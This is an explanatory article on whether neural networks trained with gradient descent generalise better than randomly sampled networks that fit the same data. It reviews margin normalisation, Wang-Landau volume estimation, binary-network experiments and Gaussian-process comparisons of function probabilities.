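The accuracies in the table are from one pair of digits and one set of 16 images, but the pattern was the same for the digits 3 and 5, for two pairs of CIFAR-10 classes, and for training sets of 4 and 32 images. Random networks that fit the training data do generalise, since their 82.8% accuracy is far above the 50% expected from guessing. On training sets this small, though, trained networks generalise much better.

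### Equal training error, unequal margins

Peleg and Hein also object to the loss bins. Two networks can have the same training error, and even the same training loss, while separating the classes very differently.

Networks that fit the training data can differ in true error because they differ in margin, the distance from a training example to the decision boundary, where the network's label changes. Suppose a one-dimensional classifier has one adjustable number, a cut-off t, and labels every input above t positive. The training set is a negative example at −1 and a positive one at 1, the true cut-off is 0, and new inputs are uniform between −1 and 1. Any t between −1 and 1 fits the training set. If t is uniform over that range, the mean true error is 25%. If we keep only classifiers whose boundary is at least 0.8 from both examples, t must lie between −0.2 and 0.2, and the mean error falls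 to 5%. Both groups have zero training error, so if we mixed them in a comparison, we would attribute the effect of the margin to something else.

A loss threshold indirectly selects for margin, the distance from the training examples to the network's decision boundary. For the logistic loss on an example to be at most 0.1, g must be at least 2.25. If L is the fastest rate at which g can change as the input moves, the example must be at least 2.25/L from the boundary. Among networks with the same L, the threshold therefore removes those whose boundary passes within 2.25/L of a training example.

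But L varies between networks, and an unnormalised loss depends on both L and the margin. Multiplying the last layer of a bias-free ReLU network by ten leaves the decision boundaries unchanged, yet it raises g from 0.5 to 5 and cuts the loss from 0.47 to 0.007. A steep network with a small margin can therefore pass a loss threshold that a flatter network with a large margin fails. To compare margins, we have to divide out the scale of the outputs.

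Chiang and colleagues did normalise, dividing each layer's weights by their Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of their squares) before computing the loss. Peleg and Hein accept this for networks of the same architecture, but not for comparing different widths. The product of the layers' norms is an upper limit on L, and this limit can be much too high in wide networks. For example, a layer that passes n signals through unchanged doesn't stretch distances at all, but its norm is √n. The norm is 2 for four signals and 10 for a hundred, so normalising shrinks the same outputs five times more in the wider layer. A wide network therefore needs a larger real margin to fall in the same loss bin.

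Peleg and Hein instead estimate L from the network's behaviour. They calculate the gradient of g with respect to the input at every training and test example, and divide g by the largest gradient they find. But g may change faster somewhere between the examples, so the estimate of L can be too low, and the normalised value of g no longer guarantees a minimum distance to the boundary.

The choice of normalisation reverses one of Chiang and colleagues' conclusions. They reported that wider networks have better random solutions, because accuracy within a loss bin increased with width. Peleg and Hein reproduced this with the Frobenius norm, but with their own normalisation, accuracy within a bin decreased with width. Because of this, and because some bins contained no random networks, Peleg and Hein base their main conclusions on average test accuracy over all fitting networks, which doesn't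 depend on any normalisation.

Margin doesn't explain all of SGD's advantage in these experiments. Peleg and Hein also looked at properly initialized SGD after one pass through the data, when its normalized losses were similar to those of the random networks. Within the same loss bin, SGD still had higher average accuracy.

Comparing networks only within bins of similar margin can also hide an effect of the optimiser. If SGD generalises better partly because it finds larger margins, matching the margins removes that part of its advantage, and the comparison shows only whether trained networks have some other advantage. Comparing all fitting networks would show whether typical ones do as well as trained ones, as the volume hypothesis predicts, but Chiang and colleagues' favourable results came mostly from comparisons at equal margin.

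### Width and depth

Peleg and Hein also varied the architecture to separate its effects from the optimiser's. They attribute an effect to the architecture if it appears in random and trained networks alike, and to SGD if it appears only in the trained networks. They tested LeNets, fully connected networks and small ResNets, which are convolutional networks with residual connections. For each width or depth and each training set size, they collected 100 fitting networks per procedure and repeated this on four training sets.

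The LeNets for MNIST had between 269 and 43,746 parameters, depending on their width. SGD's accuracy increased with width for all three architectures. The random networks' accuracy stayed about the same, apart from a slight improvement in the narrower LeNets on CIFAR-10. Peleg and Hein conclude that the benefit of width comes from SGD, which found larger margins in wider networks. They also trained the narrowest network on 400 examples, and it did well on new images. So the narrow network has good weights too, but SGD doesn't find them from a few examples.

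The success probability also stayed roughly constant as width increased. This isn't independent evidence, because the accuracy of the fitting networks determines how fast the success probability falls with each new example. If wide and narrow networks have the same success probability at every training set size, the ones that fit must also have about the same accuracy on the next example. However, *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* proves that Guess and Check gets worse as width increases in matrix factorisation, a simplified model built by multiplying weight matrices together.

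To test the effect of depth, Peleg and Hein started with a LeNet of two convolutional and three fully connected layers and repeatedly removed the largest layer. Deeper random networks did worse and had a lower success probability. SGD's accuracy also fell with depth or stayed the same. Peleg and Hein attribute the harm to the architecture but don't claim that depth is harmful in general.

The attribution is more convincing for hard tasks than for easy ones. On hard pairs such as the digits 3 and 5, both the SGD-trained and the random networks got worse with depth. On 0 and 7, the LeNets trained with SGD compensated for the extra depth but the random ones did not, so the optimiser mattered there too.

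All these results are for small training sets. Peleg and Hein used only two classes at a time, with at most 32 examples for MNIST and 24 for CIFAR-10, apart from a check with 128 images of the digits 0 and 7. They speculate that, with enough data, depth might help random networks as it does trained ones, but sampling took too much computation for them to test this. Pakman and colleagues have since reached 300 and 600 examples by estimating volumes with a method that doesn't rely on random draws fitting the training data.

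### Controls for a fair comparison

The random and trained networks need the same architecture, including the same treatment of biases, and the same training images. A set of 16 images can be unusually helpful or misleading, so the difference between two sets could exceed the difference between the two procedures. The comparison also needs several training sets, because a thousand networks fitted to one set give a precise result only for that set.

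The random networks and the SGD-trained networks must also have the same training error, normally zero. SGD needs suitable starting weights and enough training to continue past the point where it first fits the data. Otherwise the random networks are compared with an optimiser that has barely started, as they were with the weights between −1 and 1. Reporting SGD's test accuracy at several points during training would show how much it improves after reaching zero training error.

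A comparison should start with the average true error over all networks that fit the training data, then compare networks at equal normalised margin. If the networks differ in width or depth, the margin has to be normalised by how fast the outputs change with the input, because a product of weight norms can change with the architecture even when the margin doesn't. If two reasonable normalisations give opposite answers, neither equal-margin comparison is reliable.

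Matching margins also requires many more accepted networks. Suppose the test accuracies of random networks that fit the training data have a standard deviation of ten percentage points. A hundred such networks then give the mean to within about one point, which is more than enough to detect a 13-point gap. But if only one in 500 has a margin as large as a typical trained network's, finding a hundred matches requires 50,000 accepted networks. At a success probability of 2^−16, that takes about 3.3 billion draws for one training set of 16 images.

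## Estimating volumes too small to hit by chance

Guess and Check becomes impractical at a few dozen training examples because almost no randomly drawn networks fit them. For larger training sets, researchers replace independent draws with a walk through weight space, where each network is a modification of the one before. The rules of the walk have to control how much time it spends in each region, or the result will depend on the path it takes.

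### Linear classifiers

With a linear classifier, the walk can always stay inside the set of weights that fit the examples. Theisen and colleagues used such a walk to find the error distributions for digits and clothes mentioned at the start. They gave the weights a Gaussian distribution, which for linear classifiers is equivalent to a uniform distribution on a sphere. A classifier with weights w fits an example with input x and label y (1 or −1) if y(w·x) is positive, so each example cuts weight space in half along a flat boundary.

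The walk uses an existing algorithm called LIN-ESS, which takes advantage of the flat boundaries. Starting from weights w that fit every example, it draws a fresh Gaussian vector v and considers all the mixtures

w cos θ + v sin θ.

The mixture fits any one training example at exactly half of the angles θ. Each of these half-circles contains θ = 0, where the mixture equals w, so they overlap in a single arc. LIN-ESS calculates the ends of the arc and picks an angle uniformly between them.

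Suppose there are two examples. On the first, y(w·x) is 0.5 and y(v·x) is −1, so the mixture fits at angles from −153° to 27°. On the second, the two values are 1 and 2, so the mixture fits from −27° to 153°. The mixture fits both examples between −27° and 27°, so the next angle is drawn uniformly from that range. Every step gives a classifier that fits, even if v alone would have failed, and in the long run the samples follow the original Gaussian restricted to the fitting weights.

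Consecutive samples resemble each other, so Theisen and colleagues discarded the first 1,000 and then kept every tenth. To construct the classifiers that fitted 350 images of zeros and ones but got nearly every test image wrong, they trained on those images plus 433 misleading points. In a later thesis, *Beyond Worst-Case Generalization in Modern Machine Learning* (2023), Theisen concludes that such classifiers are so rare that we should expect essentially never to meet one in practice.

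The same method works for a network with one hidden layer if the incoming weights of the hidden neurons are chosen at random and then fixed, so that only the outgoing weights vary. Theisen and colleagues sampled such networks with ReLU neurons. As they increased the number of neurons and training images in proportion, the errors concentrated around a single value, which was higher for images of clothes than for images of digits. The errors of linear classifiers of Gaussian clouds also concentrated around a single value as the number of dimensions rose from 50 to 1,000.

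They could prove concentration only in a special case. Scale every input to length one and reverse the sign of those with label −1. The proof requires every pair of the resulting vectors to have the same inner product ρ, which must be positive. After n examples, the typical error is then about

(1 − ρ) / (nρ).

This is the 1/m learning curve again, with d = (1 − ρ)/ρ. If ρ is 0.1, the errors average about 1% after 900 examples, with a standard deviation of about 0.33 percentage points. After 9,000 examples, both figures are ten times smaller. The spread is still a third of the average, so with a fixed ρ, the errors concentrate only in the sense that they all approach zero. The experiments seem to show concentration around a value above zero, but this remains a conjecture.

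LIN-ESS shows how the fitting classifiers perform, but not what share of random classifiers fit. It also requires the output to be linear in the sampled weights. Theisen and colleagues considered applying it to linearised deep networks, which approximate a network's response to small weight changes, but these have too many weights for sampling to be practical. In an actual deep network, the region of fitting weights has curved boundaries and may be split into separate pieces, so a walk confined to it might never leave the piece it started in.

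### The Wang-Landau algorithm

The Wang-Landau algorithm, which physicists introduced in 2001, estimates the density of states. For a network with finitely many weight settings, this is the number of settings at each level of error. The algorithm's random walk can pass through networks that don't fit the training data.

Checking every setting would take too long. Mele and colleagues give the example of a threshold unit with 100 weights of ±1, which has about 1.3 × 10^30 settings. At one setting per nanosecond, checking them all would take more than 10^13 years. Flipping weights at random and accepting every flip doesn't help either, because the walk spends time at each level in proportion to the number of settings there, and so reaches rare levels as rarely as independent draws do.

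The Wang-Landau algorithm tries to spend equal time at every level. Let g(E) be the number of settings that make E mistakes. If the walk visits each of those settings with a probability proportional to 1/g(E), then each level gets a total of g(E) × 1/g(E) = 1, the same as every other. But g is the unknown quantity, so the algorithm has to learn it during the walk:

1. Set the estimate g(E) to 1 for every level. Start a histogram of visits at zero, and set the update factor f to e, about 2.718.
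2. Flip a few randomly chosen weights and count the mistakes the changed network makes.
3. Accept the change with probability min(1, g(old level)/g(new level)). Otherwise keep the old network.
4. Multiply g by f at the level where the walk now is, and add one visit to the histogram there. Do this after a rejected change too.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the histogram is nearly flat. A common test is that the least visited level has at least 80% of the average number of visits.
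6. Reset the histogram, replace f with its square root, and return to step 2 with the current g. Stop when f is very close to 1.

At the start, the walk favors levels it has visited less often, because each visit multiplies a level's estimate by e. It always accepts a move to a level with no more visits than the current one, but accepts a move to a level with one more visit only 37% of the time. Most flips lead to common levels, so the estimates for those levels grow until the lower acceptance rate offsets the more frequent proposals. With a large f, the walk finds the rough shape of g quickly, but each visit changes the estimate by a large factor, so f has to shrink for the result to become precise. Programs store the logarithm of g because g itself would be too large.

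The threshold unit with 30 weights of ±1 shows how much sampling this can save. Only one of its roughly one billion settings is correct, so independent draws would take about a billion attempts to find it. A random walk can instead flip one weight at a time, with the settings grouped by their number of wrong signs, which determines the unit's true error. Once the estimates of the group sizes are right, a walk that starts with 15 wrong signs reaches the correct setting after about 2,600 steps on average.

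This works because the walk crosses the range in small stages. There is one setting with no wrong signs, 30 with one, 435 with two and so on, and neighbouring levels never differ by more than a factor of 30. The algorithm only has to estimate these ratios and multiply them to get the tiny share of settings at the end, whereas rejection sampling has to hit that share in a single draw.

The algorithm is faster than random draws only if there are intermediate stages. Suppose again that one billionth of the weights have zero error and all the others have an error of 0.5. The error would not fall as the walk got closer to the zero-error weights, so finding them would take about as long as with random draws. The algorithm is useful for neural networks only if networks with few mistakes are usually near networks with slightly more.

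If the walk covers every level, the counts have to add up to the total number of settings, which is 2^N for N weights of ±1. Mele and colleagues use this total to convert relative counts into absolute ones. Dividing the count at zero mistakes by 2^N gives the success probability of Guess and Check.

However, they counted mistakes only on the training examples, which shows how many networks fit but not whether those networks generalise. To measure generalisation, the walk has to track both the training accuracy A and the test accuracy Q, and estimate g(A, Q). At the highest value of A, g then shows how the fitting networks are distributed over test accuracy. A network sampled at random from those that fit would most probably have a test accuracy near the peak of this distribution.

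### Sharing the range between walkers

A single walk over two accuracies can take too long. In replica exchange, several walkers each explore a limited range of accuracies, and neighbouring ranges overlap. Each walker has its own estimate of g. From time to time, two walkers whose networks are both in the overlap try to swap them. If the first walker's network is at level x and the second's is at level y, they swap with probability

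min(1, g₁(x)g₂(y) / (g₁(y)g₂(x))).

If the two estimates have the same shape, the ratio is 1 and the walkers always swap networks. Swapping helps because a walker confined to a narrow range can get stuck in one part of weight space. After a swap, its network can move through other ranges and return to the original range in a different part of weight space.

Each walker ends with a curve for ln g that is correct only up to an added constant. Pakman and colleagues shift these curves up or down until they match as closely as possible in the overlaps, then average them there. For one network trained on 300 MNIST images, for example, four walkers together covered test accuracies from 62% to about 72%. Each had a range about four points wide and shared about half of it with the next walker.

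### Continuous weights and the high-entropy advantage

*Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network* (2022) was an early application to generalisation. It used the Wang-Landau algorithm on a small, fully connected network that learned to classify points on spirals. Entropy here means the logarithm of a volume of weights, so high-entropy networks are the typical ones. Among networks with no training errors, the typical ones had very high test accuracy, and deeper networks did better. Peleg and Hein found that depth had the opposite effect in their random networks, so neither result is likely to hold for every task.

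In *High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks’ Generalizability* (2025; published in *npj Artificial Intelligence* in 2026), Yang, Zhang and colleagues extended the approach to arithmetic questions, tabular data, image recognition and language modelling. They treat the weights as the positions of particles and the training loss as their energy, and they confine the weights to a bounded box to keep the volume finite. Besides the random steps of the basic algorithm, they use molecular dynamics, a simulation method in which forces move all the weights at once, so the network can have continuous weights.

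For each task, Yang and colleagues estimated the volume of weight space at each combination of training loss and test performance. They then found the test performance with the most volume at low training loss and compared it with that of networks trained with SGD and other standard methods. The networks in this largest volume, which have the highest entropy, generally did better, and they call this the high-entropy advantage. If it holds in general, training doesn't need an optimiser biased toward good solutions, and the usual optimisers do worse than a random choice among low-loss networks.

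The advantage was larger in narrow networks and faded when the layers were 1,000 neurons wide. This agrees with Peleg and Hein's finding that SGD benefits from width while random networks hardly do. It also limits what the result can explain, because practical networks are wide.

The result concerns low training loss, which is a stricter condition than zero training error. In a bounded box, a network can't lower its loss indefinitely just by increasing its weights, so requiring low loss partly selects for a large margin. Chiang and colleagues also found favourable results for random networks when they compared networks with similar losses. A typical network with low loss can therefore do as well as a trained one, even if a typical one with zero training error does not.

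*Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?* applies the molecular dynamics version to grokking, where a network fits its training data long before it starts to generalise. It reports a larger high-entropy advantage than earlier work had found. It proposes that gradient methods lower the loss too quickly and get trapped in solutions that generalise badly, much as a liquid that cools too fast becomes a glass instead of a crystal. An experimental optimiser based on Wang-Landau sampling eliminated the delay in generalisation. However, grokking is unusual because ordinary training does badly for a long time, so an advantage there is little evidence of an advantage on tasks where ordinary training works well.

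### Binary networks with up to 600 examples

Pakman and colleagues wanted to explain why Yang and colleagues had found an advantage for typical networks, while Peleg and Hein had found that random networks did worse than trained ones. They suspected that the size of the training set was responsible. Peleg and Hein had mostly used 32 examples or fewer, and Yang and colleagues had used what Pakman and colleagues describe as large samples, so Pakman and colleagues tried sizes in between.

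The experiments used three small convolutional networks without biases, in which every weight is +1 or −1. The base network has one convolutional layer, a layer of 64 neurons and ten outputs, with 75,958 weights. The deeper network adds a second convolutional layer and has 76,282 weights. The wider one has 128 neurons instead of 64 and has 151,862 weights. The tasks were to recognise the ten digits of MNIST and the ten types of clothing in Fashion-MNIST, with 30, 300 or 600 training images divided equally among the classes.

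Each step of the walk flipped between three and nine weights and tested the new network on all the training images and 10,000 test images. To save time, Pakman and colleagues restricted the walkers to networks with at most five training mistakes and a test accuracy within a ten-percentage-point range. They chose this range by trial and error so that it included the peak. They stopped when ln f had fallen to 2^−17.

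The trained networks also had weights of ±1. Gradient descent can't adjust such weights gradually, so Pakman and colleagues used BinaryConnect, which adjusts underlying continuous weights and runs the network with their signs. They trained some networks with gradient descent on the full training set and others with SGD on small batches.

For the base network on MNIST, the sampled accuracy (the test accuracy at the peak) was 28.5% with 30 images, 66.6% with 300 and 75.0% with 600. Gradient descent reached 58.7%, 83.2% and 88.5%, so the gap fell from 30.2 percentage points to 16.6 and then 13.5. The table shows how far ahead the trained networks were in every case.

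| Task and network | Gradient descent, 30 images | 300 | 600 | SGD, 30 images | 300 | 600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, base | 30.2 | 16.6 | 13.5 | 27.4 | 11.7 | 6.7 |
| MNIST, deeper | 25.7 | 8.3 | 12.6 | 16.7 | 6.5 | 7.1 |
| MNIST, wider | 28.6 | 15.4 | 11.9 | 27.1 | 14.9 | 10.2 |
| Fashion-MNIST, base | 27.1 | 14.4 | 9.1 | 24.6 | 7.3 | 8.4 |
| Fashion-MNIST, deeper | 21.2 | 11.3 | 5.4 | 17.5 | 6.1 | 6.8 |
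| Fashion-MNIST, wider | 27.8 | 15.5 | 11.5 | 25.6 | 14.9 | 11.7 |

All 12 gaps shrink between 30 and 300 images. Between 300 and 600, eight shrink and four grow. Three of the increases are about one point or less, which is small compared with the variation between training runs. The fourth is larger and is for the deeper network on MNIST, where gradient descent's lead grows from 8.3 to 12.6 points. Its accuracy rises by 6.7 points, while the sampled accuracy rises by only 2.4.

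Pakman and colleagues conclude that the optimiser matters most when data are scarce, and that typical fitting networks approach the accuracy of trained ones as the training set grows. The table supports the trend, but trained networks still lead in every comparison at 600 images, by 5.4 to 13.5 points. These experiments don't show that the gap would eventually close.

The difference in accuracy also shrinks partly because both accuracies are approaching 100%, which would shrink it even if one network kept making twice as many mistakes as the other. On MNIST, the typical fitting base network makes 1.7 times as many errors as gradient descent with 30 images, 2.0 times as many with 300 and 2.2 times as many with 600, so by this measure the advantage of gradient descent grows. On Fashion-MNIST, the ratio falls from 1.7 to 1.4. The claim that gradient descent loses its advantage is therefore much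 better supported on Fashion-MNIST than on MNIST.

The optimiser's advantage doesn't seem to come from the randomness of small batches, since gradient descent on the full training set had a higher average accuracy than SGD in 16 of the 18 cases. But both methods used a single fixed learning rate, and some of the SGD results varied widely. Better tuning might have widened the gaps.

As the training sets grew, the peaks in the density curves became sharper, so the networks that fit the data were more alike in test accuracy. Theisen and colleagues found the same for linear classifiers. A sharper peak is a better summary of what random sampling would produce, but trained networks don't necessarily become more typical. Near the peak, the density of networks at a distance x from it is roughly proportional to exp(−cx²/2), where c measures how sharp the peak is. If the distance between the trained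 networks and the peak halves while c increases more than fourfold, networks as good as the trained ones become even rarer relative to those at the peak.

The experiments can't always measure this rarity. For the base network with 600 MNIST images, the estimated curve spans ten percentage points including the peak at 75.0%, so it can't extend beyond 85.0%, but gradient descent reached 88.5%.

Architecture had different effects here than in Peleg and Hein's experiments. The wider network had a higher sampled accuracy than the base network in five of six comparisons and nearly tied it in the sixth, whereas Peleg and Hein's random networks hardly benefited from width. Adding a layer raised sampled accuracy in three of the six cases and lowered it in the other three.

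### How far data size explains the disagreement

Yang and colleagues' MNIST experiment fits poorly with an explanation based on the number of training examples. It used only 250 images, fewer than the 300 in Pakman and colleagues' middle case, so trained networks should have been well ahead if the absolute size of the training set were the deciding factor.

The network in that experiment had only 362 weights, however, or about 0.7 images per weight. That is nearly 90 times as many as Pakman and colleagues' base network had with 600 images. The number of examples per weight, which Haussler and colleagues also used for their learning curves, might explain the disagreement better. It would also fit the loss of the advantage in wide networks.

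Peleg and Hein's results suggest that this ratio acts mainly through the optimiser, since the gap grew in their wider networks because the trained networks got better, not because the random ones got worse.

The experiments also differ in the type of weights, the tasks, and whether they select for low loss or zero error. To separate these explanations, someone would have to vary the training set and the width independently in one network and measure typical accuracy each time.

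### What the estimate costs and how to check it

The walks were slow even though the networks were small. Each walker had its own graphics processor and took about 1.5 million steps an hour. With 300 or 600 images, a full run took between 274 and 645 hours. The longest run, for the wider network on 600 MNIST images, lasted almost 27 days, with about 970 million steps per walker.

Guess and Check would be infeasible at this size. Each new example multiplies the share of random networks that fit all the examples by roughly the average accuracy of those that fit the earlier ones. For the base network on MNIST, the last 300 images alone would multiply the expected number of draws by between 10^37 and 10^53.

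A Wang-Landau estimate needs more checking than a sample from Guess and Check, whose accepted networks are exact draws. A flat histogram shows that the walk visited every level about equally often, but not that it reached every region of weight space within a level. For example, walkers limited to five training mistakes could completely miss a large group of fitting networks that connects to the rest only through networks with more mistakes.

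One check is to compare two walkers' curves where they overlap. If no vertical shift makes the curves match, at least one walker hasn't converged. But even if they match, both walkers may have missed the same region.

Independent runs from different starting points are a better check for missed regions. Pakman and colleagues plot four such runs for the deeper network with 30 MNIST images to show how much the estimates typically vary. Gaps of a few points matter most for the larger training sets, where each additional run takes weeks.

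A program that estimates these volumes can be checked against exact results for simple models. In Mele and colleagues' single-layer networks, reversing the sign of every weight swaps right and wrong answers, so the density of states must be symmetric. For the threshold unit with 30 weights, the correct count at each level is a binomial coefficient. A program that fails these checks can't be trusted on a convolutional network, but passing them doesn't prove that it will properly explore a much larger weight space.

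Even a perfect estimate for binary networks may not apply to continuous ones. Pakman and colleagues say they aim to isolate basic geometric effects, not to model modern large-scale training. Binary networks can't have zero weights, which could weaken their simplicity bias and so lower their typical accuracy. BinaryConnect may also find worse solutions than ordinary gradient descent, which would make the gap between trained and typical accuracy look smaller.

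The small-sample results at least agree in direction for binary and continuous weights. Peleg and Hein used continuous weights, and their trained networks also did much better than randomly sampled ones. A more direct comparison would use Guess and Check to sample the same architecture separately with binary and continuous weights. This is still feasible on a task with 16 images and two classes, and it would show how much restricting weights to binary values changes typical accuracy, at least for a training set of that size.

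## Checking whether trained networks behave like random samples

Most comparisons so far between trained networks and random networks that fit the same data have used average accuracy. This measure can show that the two groups differ, but not that they are alike, because two learners with the same average accuracy can still tend to produce different functions.

### From mean error to individual functions

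This example uses the threshold unit again, with AND as the correct rule. Four possible functions match AND on the training inputs, (0,0) and (1,1). The table compares two invented learners with a random unit that fits the training data.

| Function | True error | Random unit that fits | Learner A | Learner B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 0 | 1/7 | 3/7 | 1/7 |
| Copy x₁ | 1/4 | 2/7 | 0 | 4/7 |
| Copy x₂ | 1/4 | 2/7 | 0 | 0 |
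| OR | 1/2 | 2/7 | 4/7 | 2/7 |
| Mean error | | 2/7 | 2/7 | 2/7 |

The weakest test compares mean errors, and both learners pass it. Comparing the whole error distribution rules out learner A, which never has an error of 1/4. Learner B passes this second test because it has errors of 0, 1/4 and 1/2 with the same probabilities as random units. Detecting that learner B never copies x₂ requires comparing the probabilities of individual functions.

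This matters when the inputs change. Suppose (0,1) stops occurring and (1,0) takes its place, so that half the inputs are (1,0). Copying x₁ now has an error of 1/2, and copying x₂ has an error of 0. The mean error of the random units stays at 2/7, but learner B's mean error rises to 3/7.

The strongest test, which compares how often individual functions appear, also takes the most computation. A few hundred networks are usually enough to estimate a mean error, but a function with a probability of one in 10,000 appears only about 100 times in a million runs. Even with a million runs, the test covers only the inputs used to compare the networks.

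### A million training runs

Mingard and colleagues ran the strongest test on networks with realistic training sets, usually of 10,000 images. They compared P_SGD(f|S), the probability that training on the set S produces the function f, with P_B(f|S), the probability that random sampling conditioned on S produces f.

To estimate the first probability, they drew fresh starting weights, trained the network until it made no training errors, and recorded its labels on a fixed set of test images, usually 100. They repeated this between ten thousand and a million times and counted how often each pattern of labels appeared. In these experiments, a "function" is one of these patterns, so two networks that disagree only on other images count as the same function.

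Guess and Check can't estimate the second probability, because random weights would never fit 10,000 images. Mingard and colleagues used a Gaussian process instead. As the layers of a random network get wider, its raw outputs on any set of inputs approach a joint Gaussian distribution. The architecture and the weight distribution determine the covariances, so a computer can calculate them without drawing any weights.

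Formulas also exist for conditioning a Gaussian on known values. If y holds the target outputs for the training inputs, the outputs on the test inputs have

mean K\*ᵀ(K + σ²I)⁻¹y and covariance K\*\* − K\*ᵀ(K + σ²I)⁻¹K\*.

K holds the covariances among the training inputs, K\*\* those among the test inputs, and K\* those between the two groups. A small σ² allows for a slight misfit. Drawing outputs from this distribution and keeping only their signs gives one function, and repeating the draw gives an estimate of P_B.

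This treats classification as regression. The labels become targets of −1 and 1, and the formula conditions on outputs close to those targets, whereas Guess and Check only requires the right sign. The results can differ. Suppose there is one training input, labelled 1, and one test input, and their outputs have variance 1 and correlation 0.8. The test output is positive 91% of the time if the training output has to be exactly 1, but 80% of the time if the training output only has to be positive.

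### How well the probabilities agree

The main experiment used a fully connected network with two hidden layers of 1,024 ReLU neurons, which learned to separate even from odd MNIST digits. The test set had 100 images, which can be labeled in about 10^30 ways. Mingard and colleagues trained the network a million times with SGD and drew a million samples from the Gaussian process. The mean test error was 1.88% for SGD and 1.61% for the Gaussian process.

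The functions that appeared in both samples accounted for 97.7% of the trained networks and 99.96% of the Gaussian-process samples. The same few tens of functions made up 90% of each sample. For each of these functions, the two probabilities typically agreed to within a factor of ten.

The paper's results for the neural tangent kernel show that methods with similar mean errors can produce different functions. The kernel is another infinite-width calculation, and it approximates gradient descent with extremely small steps. Its mean error was 1.69%, closer to the Gaussian process's than SGD's was. But ten million samples from it lacked functions that accounted for 22.5% of the Gaussian process's probability and 34.2% of SGD's.

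Agreement within a factor of ten is impressive when there are 10^30 possible functions, but it allows large differences in accuracy. Suppose two learners make mistakes on only five hard images, with errors on different images independent. The first learner gets each image wrong with probability 0.2, and the second with probability 0.3. There are 32 possible functions, and the learners' probabilities agree to within a factor of eight on every one, yet the second learner makes 50% more mistakes on average.

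The example is close to the real case. Mingard and colleagues found that some test images were much harder than others, and that mistakes on different images were roughly independent. The probability of a function is therefore roughly a product of 100 probabilities, one per image, so agreement across hundreds of functions is much weaker evidence than hundreds of independent confirmations. It mostly shows that the same images are hard for both procedures, to a similar degree.

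Optimiser settings also affect the error. With the Adam optimiser and cross-entropy loss, the usual loss for classification, increasing the batch size from 32 to 512 raised the mean error from 1.13% to 2.67%. The probabilities of training finding particular functions stayed strongly correlated with P_B throughout, although P_B doesn't depend on the batch size. Mingard and colleagues call such effects second-order, which is fair when probabilities are compared on a logarithmic scale, but the larger batch size more than doubled the number of mistakes.

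### Where the agreement weakens

Convolutional networks on Fashion-MNIST gave similar results. In one version, SGD and the Gaussian process both produced the same function more than 99% of the time. The match was looser for an LSTM (a network that reads text one word at a time) trained on film reviews. Functions found by both procedures made up 77% of the training runs and 54% of the Gaussian-process samples. With only 2,200 training runs, though, many rarer functions could have been missed by chance.

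Increasing the training set from 1,000 to 20,000 digits made the probabilities agree more closely. This fits the trend Pakman and colleagues found in average accuracy.

Random labels had the opposite effect. When Mingard and colleagues randomised 20% of the training labels, SGD's mean error was 13.4% and the Gaussian process's was 5.8%. Functions that both methods found still made up 99.3% of the Gaussian-process samples, but only 24.3% of the trained networks. SGD found nearly all the functions that were likely under random sampling, but also many unlikely ones.

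They argue that the agreement depends on how unevenly the prior spreads its probability. If one function occupies a billion times more volume than the others, almost any search from random weights will tend to reach it. When many functions have similar volumes, the details of the optimiser affect the result more. So the close match in the main experiment is evidence about easy tasks with plenty of clean data. Mingard and colleagues suggest that the optimiser's bias may be larger on tasks with higher error.

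### How much rests on the Gaussian process

Almost all of these experiments use the Gaussian process in place of conditioned samples, and it is exact only for infinitely wide networks. Mingard and colleagues used wide layers to keep the difference small. With cross-entropy loss, conditioning on signs leads to a distribution with no simple formula, so they also needed expectation propagation, which approximates that distribution with a Gaussian.

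This second step tends to make the probabilities too low, so for most of the cross-entropy comparisons the researchers multiplied all the estimates by a constant. Those comparisons test whether the relative probabilities agree, but are much weaker evidence about their absolute values.

One experiment avoided both approximations. It used the network with seven yes-or-no inputs that Valle Pérez and colleagues had studied. Mingard and colleagues drew its weights ten billion times and kept the networks that were right on 32 chosen inputs out of 128. Each function's probability among these networks correlated with its probability under SGD and was of similar size. With cross-entropy loss, though, SGD found the most likely function about twice as often as random sampling did. Because that function dominated the results, this difference could noticeably change the mean error.

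The experiment also tested the approximations. Expectation propagation's estimates were accurate for the simplest rules but far too low for the more complex ones. The regression version did better. This direct check is reassuring, but it covers only the cases in which agreement was most likely, because the correct rules had to be ones that random weights produce fairly often. Otherwise, Guess and Check would have found too few networks.

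### The feature-learning objection

Training usually changes a network's hidden layers. In an image network, early neurons may come to respond to edges and later ones to parts of objects. A Gaussian process leaves out this feature learning, because in the infinite-width limit, conditioning on the training data changes only the distribution of the last layer's weights. Critics conclude that SGD and the Gaussian process learn by different mechanisms, and that their agreement on small tasks may not carry over to large ones, where features could matter more.

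Defenders of the paper reply that the Gaussian process is only a tool for calculating how much volume each function occupies. That calculation can be accurate even if it doesn't describe the hidden layers. They add that drawing the early layers at random, freezing them, and then drawing the last layer at random produces accepted networks that compute each function with the same probability as if all the layers were drawn together. On this view, feature learning mainly lets a narrow network fit data that it couldn't fit with random early layers, and doesn't by itself make the network generalise better.

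The argument about frozen layers is correct if only one random last layer is drawn for each set of early layers. Suppose half of all random early layers are type A, for which a random last layer fits the data 10% of the time, and half are type B, for which it fits 0.1% of the time. With one draw each, 99% of the accepted networks have type A early layers. If the researcher instead redraws the last layer until it fits, only half of the accepted networks have type A early layers. Conditioning on the data can therefore select useful early layers in a finite network, and the infinite-width calculation omits this selection.

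The reply also assumes that SGD finds functions in proportion to their volume, which is the claim being tested. Hidden layers do change in some infinite-width versions of gradient descent, so width alone doesn't explain the lack of feature learning in a Gaussian process.

However, a change in features doesn't necessarily help. *Feature learning is decoupled from generalization in high capacity neural networks* (2025) argues that existing theories measure how strongly training alters a network's internal representation, and that the strength of this change is separate from its effect on generalisation. The objection would be much stronger if there were a task on which finite networks learn useful features and SGD generalises well, but real conditioned samples of the same networks don't generalise well.

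### The volume around one trained network

Scherlis and Belrose start from a single trained network and estimate the probability that a random draw of weights would land near it. For Pythia 31M, they estimate this probability at one in 10 to the power of 360 million.

A network counts as near if its predictions differ only slightly from the trained network's, and if the same is true of every network on the straight line between them. The limit is usually 0.01 nats of KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The estimator works as follows:

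1. Pick a random direction in weight space, starting from the trained weights.
2. Use binary search to find the distance r at which the predictions have changed by the permitted amount.
3. Repeat this for many directions, average rⁿ, where n is the number of weights, and multiply by the volume of a ball of radius 1.

This gives the ordinary volume. The second version gives the probability under Gaussian initialization by integrating the Gaussian density along each line instead of using rⁿ.

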